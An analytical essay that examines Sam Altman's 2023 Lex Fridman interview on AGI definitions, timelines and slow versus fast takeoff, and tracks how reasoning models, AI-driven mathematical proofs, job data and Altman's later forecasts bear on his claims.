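# Sam Altman on AGI timelines and takeoff in his March 2023 interview with Lex Fridman

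## The interview and how to read its claims

On Monday 20 March 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, recorded a long interview with Lex Fridman, a programmer and podcast host. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its newest language model, six days earlier. The two men discussed political bias, jobs, Elon Musk and a bank collapse, but kept returning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Altman explained what he thought was still missing, how fast he hoped the change would happen and what frightened him about it. He did not name a year in which he expected AGI to arrive. He acknowledged that OpenAI might never build AGI, but said that making people far more capable would still be a huge win.

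The interview is hard to check against later events because it contains a few predictions and many hopes, guesses and promises that sound like predictions.

Episode 367 came out on 25 March and lasts two hours and 28 minutes, according to the listing for the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Sam Altman* (2023). Altman indicates the recording date in The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, where he remarks that it is Monday and that GPT-4 launched the previous Tuesday.

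Altman and his co-founders announced OpenAI at the end of 2015 as a nonprofit that would work on AGI, when, as he recalled, people thought the idea was insane. The nonprofit could not raise enough money, so it set up a commercial subsidiary that capped investors' returns, at first at 100 times their stake. By March 2023 the nonprofit still held voting control, and Microsoft had recently announced an investment that press reports put at $10 billion. The company's products were language models, programs that learn to predict the next word from enormous amounts of text and pick up a great deal of knowledge in the process. ChatGPT, which let people use one of these models through a simple chat window, had come out in November 2022. Altman had thought it might become the tenth-fastest-growing product in history, but it became the fastest. He described GPT-4, the stronger model that followed, to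 Fridman as a very early AI, slow and buggy, comparable to the first computers.

Altman's remarks carried weight partly because he had seen more than his listeners. OpenAI finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and spent months testing it, so he had known the model for more than half a year by the time the company released it. He also ran the company that would act on his opinions. He told Fridman which future he thought best and added that OpenAI organized itself to push for it, which an academic forecaster could not say. But he was also spending other people's billions on the premise that AGI was within reach, which is a reason to discount his claims. The discount can probably be small here, since he spent a fair part of the interview playing down GPT-4.

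### The terms

In this debate, a *timeline* is the time until AGI first exists. Short timelines mean years and long ones mean decades. *Takeoff* is the period between the first AGI and *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans. The two are separate. AGI could arrive in 2050 and become superintelligence within weeks, or arrive next year and improve gradually for a decade.

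The meaning of "fast takeoff" shifts during the interview. When Fridman raised the worry about a fast takeoff, Altman suggested "in days" as the timescale, and Fridman agreed. About two minutes later, Altman offered a choice between a takeoff of one year and one of ten, then said the slow case could be five years instead. So a one-year takeoff counts as fast in the interview, though someone worried about a takeoff in days would consider a year a long time.

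*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. OpenAI's working method in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Altman briefly described to Fridman. A model trained only on text contains a lot of knowledge but is hard to use. In the simplest version of RLHF, human raters pick the better of two answers from the model. The developers then use those choices as a reward signal in further training, which makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. Altman thought it remarkable how little data this took. He credited ChatGPT's success to RLHF and the chat interface rather than the underlying model.

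### What counts as AGI

OpenAI was using two definitions of AGI at the time of Altman's interview with Fridman. The older one comes from its Charter, a statement of principles published in April 2018, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system must act largely on its own and do most paid work better than people, not just as well. The Charter's definition leaves open whether to measure that work by jobs, hours or wages, and whether to include work such as nursing and plumbing, which would require very good robots.

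OpenAI's newer definition of AGI is looser than the one in its Charter. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023, a month before the interview, uses the phrase "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* repeats it. The phrase doesn't mention autonomy or the economy. Some readers had treated the two ideas as the same from the start. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quoted the Charter's definition and said in the next sentence that OpenAI wanted to make machines smarter than people.

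Suppose a company builds a system that answers any question in law, medicine or physics better than the best specialist, but only when someone asks, and that keeps no memory of the conversation. This system is very plausibly AGI under the 2023 wording but not under the Charter's, because it cannot take over a job and see it through without a person in charge. Two people could therefore agree on all the facts about the system and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived.

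Altman used a third standard when Fridman asked why GPT-4 was not an AGI. He answered that specific definitions were beginning to matter, but didn't offer one. The alternative, he said, was "I know it when I see it", and by that test GPT-4 did not feel close. He said that if he read a science fiction novel in which the AGI character was GPT-4, he would think it was a bad book. The passage comes at about one hour and two minutes in Auphonic's *Sam Altman*, an automatic transcript with time stamps. One advantage of this kind of test is that a developer cannot game it by training a model to pass a particular exam. But the test depends on one person's judgment, so nobody else can apply it, and that person may expect more each year.

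The looseness of Altman's standard caused trouble later. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". This is close to Altman's 2023 standard, which also relied on feel, and Brockman's remark implies that Astra more or less met it. But nobody had shown that Astra met the Charter's standard. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, found no public evidence that it outperformed people at most economically valuable work, and settled on "proto-AGI".

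People were already divided in the same way over GPT-4's own generation of models. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in a 2023 essay that AGI was already here, because language models could do things they had not been directly trained to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that he treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but had the generality that the G in AGI stands for. On this view Altman was wrong to say that GPT-4 was "definitely not" an AGI, though he seems to have been using the word for something more demanding, as many people in the industry did by then.

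Altman was not always consistent about how demanding his standard for AGI was. When Fridman asked whether large language models were the way to build AGI, Altman replied directly, then said that a *superintelligence* must be able to add significantly to scientific knowledge. Readers could easily mistake that condition for his definition of AGI, because he gave it in answer to a question about AGI.

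The definition of AGI had practical consequences. OpenAI's Charter commits it to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. The suggested trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years, which nobody can estimate without knowing what counts as AGI. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft also gave AGI a special status, and Altman told Fridman that few other companies of that size would have understood why. The agreement no longer gives AGI that status. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes Brockman calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and concludes that it has become a marketing term, which is harsh but not obviously unfair.

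### Forecasts, preferences, conditionals and promises

Even with the definition settled, a reader needs to know what kind of statement Altman is making. Much of what he said about the future falls into one of four categories, and later events bear on each differently.

Some of Altman's statements are forecasts. When asked which jobs language models might replace, he picked customer service and said he could see far fewer such jobs "relatively soon". Someone could check this by counting call-centre workers. But Altman hedged it twice, saying that he was not certain and that he "could believe it", and he set no deadline, so a judge has to decide how long "soon" lasts and how much credit a hedged forecast deserves.

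Altman's best-known remark on takeoff expresses a preference, although it contains the words "most likely". He said that slow takeoff with short timelines is "the most likely good world". People drop the word "good", but he meant that if things go well, this is probably how they will have gone. He did not say how likely slow takeoff with short timelines is overall, so a fast takeoff would not refute him, though it would be what he said he feared. Evidence can bear on his reasons, such as his factual claim that a slow takeoff is harder to get if timelines are long.

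Altman said that if an oracle told him from the far future that GPT-10 had turned out to be a true AGI with only small new ideas added, he could believe it, though he would have expected to need a big one. This is a conditional remark, not a prediction that GPT-10 will be an AGI. There is nothing to score unless the condition comes true, and even then he committed himself only to not being astonished. The remark is still useful because it shows that he evidently did not hold his expectation about the big new idea very firmly.

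Altman also made promises in the interview. Fridman asked how OpenAI would keep safety first under pressure from Google, Meta and others. Altman replied that others would surely get ahead in various ways by taking shortcuts, and that OpenAI would not take them. His statement about competitors is a forecast, but his statement about OpenAI is a promise that he was in a position to keep, whereas he could not control the general direction of the technology. An honest forecast can turn out wrong through no fault of the forecaster, but a company breaks a promise because someone there decides to. Altman did not say which shortcuts he meant, so anyone who wants to hold him to the promise has to decide what counts as one.

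Of these four kinds of claim, only a forecast can simply come true or false. Whether someone kept a promise is a judgment about their conduct, and it depends on what the promise covered. It would therefore be a mistake to combine all four kinds into a percentage that Altman got right.

### Who is speaking, and what listeners heard

The automatic transcript from Auphonic has time stamps but no speaker names, and Altman asks many of the questions, so it is easy to attribute a statement to the wrong person. The takeoff exchange, which lasts less than a minute and a half, is the easiest to misattribute. Altman opened it by laying out a two-by-two grid (AGI soon or late, takeoff slow or fast) and asking which box is safest, a question readers would naturally attribute to the interviewer. Fridman answered that "now" felt safer, and Altman agreed. The dates in the grid, next year or in 20 years,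 were also Altman's, but he offered them as options to choose between, not as estimates of when AGI will arrive.

The next exchange is also easy to misattribute. Altman asks whether GPT-4 is an AGI, and Fridman gives the long reply that a model might already be capable of superintelligence and need only a few more tricks to unlock it. If that reply were attributed to Altman, it would be the most alarming claim in the interview, and it would contradict his next remark, that GPT-4 is definitely not an AGI.

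The Singju Post labels the speakers correctly in both exchanges, but not throughout. It attributes to Fridman a speech comparing the race for bigger models to the old race for faster processor chips. The speaker goes on to describe what "we" at OpenAI do well, so it must be Altman. The safest check is usually to look for a "we" or a reference to something the other man said. Machine-made headings are even less reliable. Auphonic lists a chapter called "Elon Musk: A Super Visionary" at the point where Altman is praising Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft.

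Human listeners also made mistakes. Soon after the episode came out, one listener posted notes online for readers concerned with AI safety. The listener wrote that Altman was not surprised by GPT-4 and guessed that progress therefore felt slow to Altman. But Altman had said only that the *reception* of GPT-4 did not surprise him. The listener also thought Altman said little in the episode that he had not already said in other recent interviews.

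The replies to those notes were mixed. One person, who had been suspicious of OpenAI, listened to the whole episode and came away thinking better of its strategy, mainly because early releases had caught the attention of governments and given people time to adapt while the stakes were low. Another was amused by Altman's response when asked to "steelman" (put in its strongest form) the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who warns that AI will probably kill everyone. This commenter thought that Altman, like other guests on the show, had skipped the task. Altman had recommended one of Yudkowsky's essays as the best statement of the case and said he disagreed with much of it, but he didn't go into the arguments. A few comments in one discussion are thin evidence of how the wider audience took the interview, but they show that people who followed the subject closely heard a restatement of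 OpenAI's position more than news.

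## When AGI would come and what it still needed

Altman told Fridman that AGI did not feel close. He thought large language models were "part of the way" there, but that AGI would also need "other super important things". Fridman asked whether one of them was a body, so that the system could experience the world directly. Altman didn't think so, though he would not say any of this with certainty. He expected that a system would need important expansions of the GPT approach to be really good at discovering new fundamental science, and OpenAI did not yet have the ideas for them. "We're trying to find them," he said. The exchange runs from about 47 to 49 minutes in Auphonic's transcript.

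Fridman disagreed mildly, suggesting that the text GPT had already learned from might be enough for deep breakthroughs if someone prompted the model correctly. Altman answered with his remark about GPT-10, which amounts to saying that he expected AGI to need one big new idea but could believe that very small ones would be enough. Eighteen months later, OpenAI released a model that provides a test of that expectation.

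### What reasoning models added

The model was o1, which OpenAI previewed on 12 September 2024. It was the company's first *reasoning model*, a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers.

GPT-4 produces its answer one word or word fragment at a time and uses about the same amount of computation for each. If a user asks for the result of a hard calculation straight away, the model can do very little computation before answering. It does better when it writes out its working. But GPT-4 learned to do this mainly by imitating human text, and in RLHF the human raters rewarded the answers they preferred, which were not always correct.

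Reasoning models go through a further stage of training. OpenAI has not published its full method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar one in January 2025. The developers collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics or code that must pass tests. The model attempts each problem many times, writing out its working, and the program marks the final answers. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to those differences. Attempts in which the model happens to double-check a step or abandon a dead end are right more often, so training makes it do both more often, without anyone having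 to show it how to reason.

The finished model may write thousands of words of working before it answers, and it tends to get more problems right when it can write more. This gave developers a new way to use computing power, besides larger models and more text. OpenAI reported that o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model until then.

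Altman already had a fair idea of the weakness that o1 later addressed, even if he did not know how to fix it. About 14 minutes into the 2023 interview, he said he suspected that too much of GPT-4's processing power went into using the model as a database instead of as a reasoning engine.

The size of the improvement is a good reason to think this was the big new idea. A jump from 12% to 74% without a new kind of network is far more than OpenAI's usual small gains, and competitors copied the method within months. The method also fits what Altman asked for, since he spoke of expanding the GPT approach, not replacing it.

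But the idea was not very new. A reasoning model is still a language model that predicts the next word, and OpenAI was already using reinforcement learning in RLHF. The main change was to take the reward from an automatic checker instead of from human raters. DeepSeek's experiments show that little else is needed. To train a model called R1-Zero, its researchers started from an ordinary language model, gave it no worked examples, and rewarded only correct answers and a tidy format. Its score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 71%. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) found that the original models, given enough tries, solve at least as many problems as the versions trained to reason. This suggests that the training mostly makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. But the study used fairly small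 open models from early 2025, and the result may not hold for the much longer training that came later.

OpenAI also had part of the idea when Altman spoke. Ten weeks after the interview, its researchers published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a paper on training a model to check each step of a mathematical solution.

In 2023 Altman expected AGI to need a novel addition to the GPT approach, but allowed that small ideas might be enough. His later remarks favour the second possibility. In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* he explained the progress of AI in three words, "deep learning worked". Early in 2026 he told Forbes that AGI would still need "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" but probably not a big one (quoted in Techyes' *Sam Altman kinda sorta almost declares AGI*). So he was right that the GPT approach needed an important addition, but he probably overestimated how novel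 it would have to be.

### Discovery as a test of superintelligence

Altman said a system had to be able to add significantly to scientific knowledge to count as superintelligence. No model could do this in March 2023. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he predicted that systems able to work out new insights would probably arrive in 2026, and they did.

The clearest cases are in mathematics. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns linear operators, which are rules that move the points of a space around while respecting addition and scaling. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every linear operator sends at least one line through the origin into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional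 Hilbert space, the setting of quantum mechanics, similarly sends some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space or the zero point alone. The paper shows that the answer is no by constructing a counterexample. An internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).

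Another internal Anthropic model had disproved a belief about algorithms two months earlier. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The known methods take about n² steps for n numbers, and computer scientists had assumed that no method could bring the exponent below 2. The model produced a proof that one can, which Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026). Their exponent is 1.9992. For a billion numbers that saves less than 2% of the steps, before counting overheads, so nobody will use the method to save time. The result matters because researchers had used the old assumption to argue that many other problems were hard.

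OpenAI has a smaller result of this kind. GPT-6 Astra helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A strict judge might not count it, because Axios credits the model only with helping.

The Anthropic results, at least, are significant additions to knowledge, so Altman's condition no longer rules out every existing system. That doesn't make these systems superintelligent, because he said only that a system without this ability is not a superintelligence, not that any system with it is one. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, contributed enough to biology for two of its developers to share a Nobel Prize, but it can't do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter. Today's general models are much broader, but they still fail at too much ordinary work to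 count as far more capable than the best humans. On the Remote Labor Index, a test made of real freelance projects, Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its strongest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, matched a human professional on 41.3% of the projects, and that GPT-6 Astra did so on about 21%.

Mathematics also suits these models unusually well, because a computer can check a proof and a mathematician needs no laboratory. Altman spoke of "new fundamental science", which in physics or medicine still requires someone to run experiments.

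In 2023 Altman treated discovery as something a *superintelligence* must be able to do, but he has since counted it towards AGI, a lower level than superintelligence. Before Astra came out, he told Allen (2026), in *Axios interview*, that he expected it to be the first model to invent new things that matter, and he called this a very AGI-like thing.

### Programmers and call centres

Altman's forecasts about work were more modest and are easier to check. He said that the next version of these systems would debug more on its own and try to catch its mistakes as it made them. He probably meant "next version" loosely, but the forecast came true, and AI systems have since done more than he described. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, to the programming language Rust in 11 days, as the only engineer supervising Claude. No one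 can read almost 49,000 lines of code a day, let alone debug them, so the AI must have found and fixed most of its own errors.

Altman also suggested that a great programmer may have one really important idea in a day, and that GPT-like models were "far away from that one thing". This has held up less well, since the 3SUM proof, clearly an important idea, came three and a half years later. The remark is still partly true of everyday software. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

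Fridman reasoned that if he was ten times as productive, the world would need far fewer programmers like him. Altman replied that if the world could have ten times as much code for the same price, it would use even more. Either could be right, depending on what economists call the elasticity of demand. Suppose this elasticity is e, so that when the price of code falls to a tenth, people want 10^e times as much of it. Each programmer now writes ten times as much, so the number of programmers changes by a factor of 10^(e−1). If e is 1.5, the world needs about three times as many programmers. If e is 0.5, it needs about a third as many, although together they write about three times as much code as before. Altman's argument holds only if e is above 1, and he gave no evidence for that beyond his sense that code was in short supply. It also depends on programmers remaining the main cost of code.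 If AI does the whole job, the amount of code can grow without creating any work for them.

The part about more code looks right. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) describes how GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, with more than 800,000 lines of new code. One engineer did most of the work, with support from a team, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Quite possibly GitHub would not have done the rewrite if it still required that much time and staff.

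The news on jobs is worse, at least for entry-level workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found from American payroll records that employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment among older developers held steady or grew. Higher interest rates and heavy hiring during the pandemic probably explain part of the fall, and the data end in July 2025, before the strongest coding agents existed.

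Altman's forecast about customer service jobs has so far come true at some companies, but not clearly across the occupation. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, said in September 2025 that AI agents had let the company cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 agents, then went back to hiring people the next year. Slow adoption may partly explain why the wider effect is unclear, since only a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Broad economic figures for 2026 are suggestive at best. Employee pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which that share is below half, according to the International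 Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Automation could help explain that, but so could a boom in profits.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI never announced a single leap from a chatbot to AGI. It released a long series of models, and these are the main steps.

| Model | Released | A telling result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, by OpenAI's estimate |
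| o1 | September 2024 (preview) | 74% on the AIME, against 12% for GPT-4o |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Fixed 74.9% of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of comparisons on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of office work |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold for hacking ability, the first of its models to do so |
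| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Ranked second overall by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Fable 5.2 |

The tests change from row to row because the models keep getting too good for them. This happened with Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles meant to compare how AI and people adapt to new problems, and OpenAI's Brockman declared the test "saturated". Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that the foundation that runs the test called Astra meaningful progress but did not claim that it was AGI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told the magazine that the test covers only fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation. He said he would be amazed if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

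OpenAI's lead was also less secure by the end of the series. Writing for OpenAI in *The Work Now Within Reach*, Friar (2026) presented Astra as the world's most intelligent model, but ten weeks later Astra's successor ranked second.

Brockman suggested that in a couple of years people might date the creation of AGI to Astra. Altman was sceptical of that kind of history in 2023, when he told Fridman that progress was a "continual exponential" and that he would have a very hard time picking out one moment. Siegler also doubts that everything will change in a single moment. The table mostly supports Altman and Siegler, though o1 is close to an exception.

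### The dates Altman gave later

When Fridman interviewed Altman again in March 2024, Altman complained that people meant very different things by AGI, but said that by the end of the decade, and possibly somewhat sooner, he expected quite capable systems that people would find remarkable. That September, he wrote in *The Intelligence Age* that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", though it could take longer. Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and three thousand is December 2032.

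From then on he made AGI sound nearer and less important. At a New York Times conference in December 2024, he guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less". Heath, who reported this for The Verge, thought Altman was trying to lower expectations. A month later, Altman wrote in a blog post called *Reflections* that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI" as it had traditionally understood the term. Futurism noted that this claim suited a company that needed ever more money and computing power. It is a large change from 2023, when he said he did not know what the missing ideas were, and o1 is the obvious explanation.

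In August 2025, around the launch of GPT-5, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in a television interview (Newsio, 2025), but he kept making forecasts without it. He expected that by 2030 there would be models that do things people cannot (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* describes a livestream that autumn where, when someone asked about AGI, he instead gave a target of a fully autonomous AI researcher by 2028. That is a better forecast than a date for AGI because outsiders might be able to check it.

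In 2026 Altman returned to the term AGI, telling Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he explained that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, by the Chinese reporter 龙, reports that he said on a podcast in July that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6 was near the threshold. He made his most definite forecast in August, when he told TIME that OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year (Heath, 2026, *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*).

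Taken at face value, Altman's expected date moved from around 2030 to the end of 2026 in less than three years. Some of that shift surely reflects real progress, since the models improved enormously. But he may also have lowered the bar. The TIME forecast, which comes due on 31 December 2026, is very hard to get wrong because outsiders may not be able to use the system and Altman himself will apply the label. That summer he also called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on another podcast, according to Information Age. Walsh agreed with the description but said the term still matters to OpenAI, because the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

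Outside forecasters mostly expect a longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) answered 2047. Allowing for the chance that it doesn't would make these dates later. Much of the gap with Altman comes from the word "every", because a single profession in which AI falls short would delay the milestone, whereas Altman's test is whether a system impresses him. The panel answered in April and May, before Astra and the autumn's proofs, so its next dates may well be earlier, though probably not by twenty years.

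## A slow takeoff that starts soon

Altman cared about the date of AGI partly because he thought it would affect how fast things moved afterwards. Counting from 2023, the two-by-two grid he put to Fridman gives these dates:

| | Takeoff lasts one year | Takeoff lasts ten years (or five) |
|---|---|---|
| Starts next year | 2024 to 2025 | 2024 to 2034 (or 2029) |
| Starts in 20 years | 2043 to 2044 | 2043 to 2053 (or 2048) |

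Altman preferred the early, slow box. In The Singju Post's transcript he tells Fridman that he is "very afraid" of fast takeoffs.

Altman preferred a slow takeoff that starts soon because he thought a slow takeoff is harder to get if timelines are long. He also mentioned "a bunch of other problems" with long timelines but didn't name them. His choice can seem strange for someone worried about safety, because a slow takeoff that starts late would seem safest, with 20 years to prepare and another ten of gradual change. A ten-year takeoff that starts in 2024 would end nine years before the late ones begin.

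A slow takeoff can still include sudden jumps. AI could barely improve for nine years and then make most of its progress in a month. In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, Hadshar and Lintz (2023) assume that Altman meant a takeoff without such jumps, and defend that as the strongest version of his view. Jumps are dangerous because developers hope to use each generation of AI to make the next one safe, for example by using GPT-5 to align GPT-6. This is less likely to work if the gap between generations is large. However, Altman's company, OpenAI, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a transition that starts slowly would probably still happen "pretty quickly in the final stages".

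### The argument for starting early

*Planning for AGI and beyond* contains the same two-by-two grid. In the passage Hadshar and Lintz quote, Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought short timelines and a slow takeoff were the safest combination. An early start would make it easier for developers to coordinate and would leave less of a *compute overhang*, meaning existing computing power that nobody yet uses for AI. A slow takeoff would give people time to adapt and to solve the safety problem by experiment.

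This justifies OpenAI's strategy only if a slower takeoff is safer, an early start makes a slow takeoff more likely, a year during takeoff is worth more than a year before it, and OpenAI has some influence over which case happens. Hadshar and Lintz examined these claims from outside the company and did not fully accept the conclusion.

A slower takeoff seems safer because governments take years to write and apply new rules, and engineers find many faults only by using a system. Hadshar and Lintz admit that a slow takeoff would also give more companies and states time to get their own powerful models. They think starting early partly offsets this, because there would still be few leading developers.

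But the benefits of gradual change don't by themselves justify going fast now, as the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), his response to OpenAI's essay. A company that wanted gradual change could release one model, wait for society and safety researchers to catch up, and then release the next. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and was preparing to release GPT-4. To defend that pace, Altman needed to show why waiting would be dangerous.

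### Compute overhang

Compute overhang was his main reason. Suppose that training the first AGI takes 100,000 chips, and that the world has 200,000 suitable ones when someone works out how to do it. The developer can immediately double the size of its system by acquiring every chip, but then it has to wait for factories to make more. If they double the world's stock every two years, the system will take 20 years to reach 2,048 times its original size.

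Now suppose nobody works out how to build AGI for those 20 years, but the factories keep going because people want chips for other things. The world then has about 205 million chips, and the first AGI still needs only 100,000. Its developer could make it 2,048 times as big in the time it takes to buy or rent the hardware.

Alexander describes a similar overhang in software. If researchers work hard now, they will find most of the easy ways to get more out of each chip, and further progress will have to wait for new data centres, which are slow to build and hard to hide. If they don't, the first AI somewhat smarter than people could find them itself and become far smarter on the hardware it already has. By the same reasoning, a ban on large training runs could be dangerous, since chips would accumulate until the ban ended.

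Altman soon seemed to act against this argument. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that he was talking to the United Arab Emirates and other investors about raising up to $7 trillion to make more chips. *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* (Lovely, 2024) pointed out that this would add to the overhang Altman had claimed to worry about a year earlier. More chips would bring AGI closer and speed up progress after it. Lovely predicted that Altman would not raise the $7 trillion, and he didn't. But in November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's commitments for computing power at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and its competitors were building on a similar scale.

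Altman could reasonably answer that an overhang consists of unused chips, and that developers now put new ones to work as soon as they arrive. But developers can also move chips quickly from one use to another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how its researchers use AI, gives an example. In August new security rules restricted work on its Astra models, and the computing power going to them in one kind of training fell by 59.2% in a week. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the loss. A company that uses a huge number of chips to answer customers' questions could likewise switch many of them to running AI researchers, if it ever had AI researchers that were good enough. So the build-out weakens Altman's argument considerably, even if few of the chips are idle.

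### Coordination

The other reason for an early start was that developers would find it easier to coordinate. Hadshar and Lintz noted that in 2023 only a handful of companies, all Western, were at the frontier. Most of them acknowledged the risks, and they needed so much computing power that everyone knew who they were.

This changed quickly. DeepSeek published its reasoning model four months after OpenAI previewed o1, and an agreement to slow down now has to include Chinese companies and probably their government. This partly supports Altman's expectation that coordination would get harder with time. But an early start helps only if developers use the early years to reach an agreement, and they mostly spent them competing. OpenAI contributed to this competition. Alexander observed in 2023 that each time OpenAI seemed to have a lead, several competitors had comparable models within months,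 so the whole field had moved closer to dangerous AI.

### What a year of takeoff is worth

Even if starting early makes a slow takeoff more likely, it leaves fewer years to prepare. Hadshar and Lintz think a slow takeoff could be worth the lost time because researchers can experiment on very powerful systems only once those systems exist, and governments and the public mostly react to what they can see. Alexander gives the example of someone studying industrial robot arms in the 1970s, who would have learned nothing useful about aligning today's AI.

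With the dates in Altman's grid, starting next year instead of in 20 years gives up 19 years of preparation, while a ten-year takeoff lasts nine years longer than a one-year takeoff. If each year before takeoff is worth 1 and each year during it is worth v, an early start that raises the chance of the ten-year takeoff from q to p gains 9v(p − q) on average and loses 19. It is therefore better only if v(p − q) is above about 2.1. Someone who thinks the chance rises from 30% to 70% must value a year of takeoff at more than 5.3 years before takeoff to prefer the early start. If the slow takeoff lasts five years instead of ten, the figure is almost 12.

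This is crude, since safety does not simply grow with the number of years, but it shows how much the argument depends on v. One reader who replied to Hadshar and Lintz guessed that time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research. With the chances above, that is high enough for a ten-year takeoff but not for a five-year one. Alexander heard lower estimates from alignment researchers, who told him existing models already gave them all the work they could handle. One thought the case for hurrying had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing to experiment on. If that is right, v falls as the models available before takeoff get better.

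### Whether OpenAI can choose

Another reader of Hadshar and Lintz objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, and that a company can only decide whether to accelerate. The reader imagined two worlds. In one, the technology allows a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, so humanity's chance of survival is 0% if companies accelerate and 1% if they don't. In the other, overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, and accelerating raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, the average chance of survival is 25% with acceleration and 3% without it.

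The numbers are invented, and the jump from 5% to 50% assumes most of what Altman would have to prove. But they show that his strategy could make sense even if OpenAI cannot control the speed of takeoff. This fits his statement to Fridman that OpenAI aimed to have the most impact in a world where takeoff is slow and starts soon, which requires only that such a world is possible. He also said that OpenAI tried to push for such a world, which requires some control over takeoff.

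### How Altman's view changed

In January 2025 Altman said a fast takeoff seemed more plausible to him than it had a couple of years earlier. He described it as taking a small number of years rather than a decade. In 2023 he had been willing to call five years slow, so part of the change may be that he defined "fast" differently.

That June he opened *The Gentle Singularity* by announcing that "the takeoff has started". He wrote that scientists already reported being two or three times as productive with AI, and that AI was helping researchers build better AI. He called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", but did not mean that AI was rewriting its own code. If researchers could do a decade's research in a year or a month, he added, progress would obviously be very different. The essay is still calm in tone. Altman expected people to get used to each new wonder, so the singularity,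 the point where AI brings change faster than people can follow, would arrive gradually.

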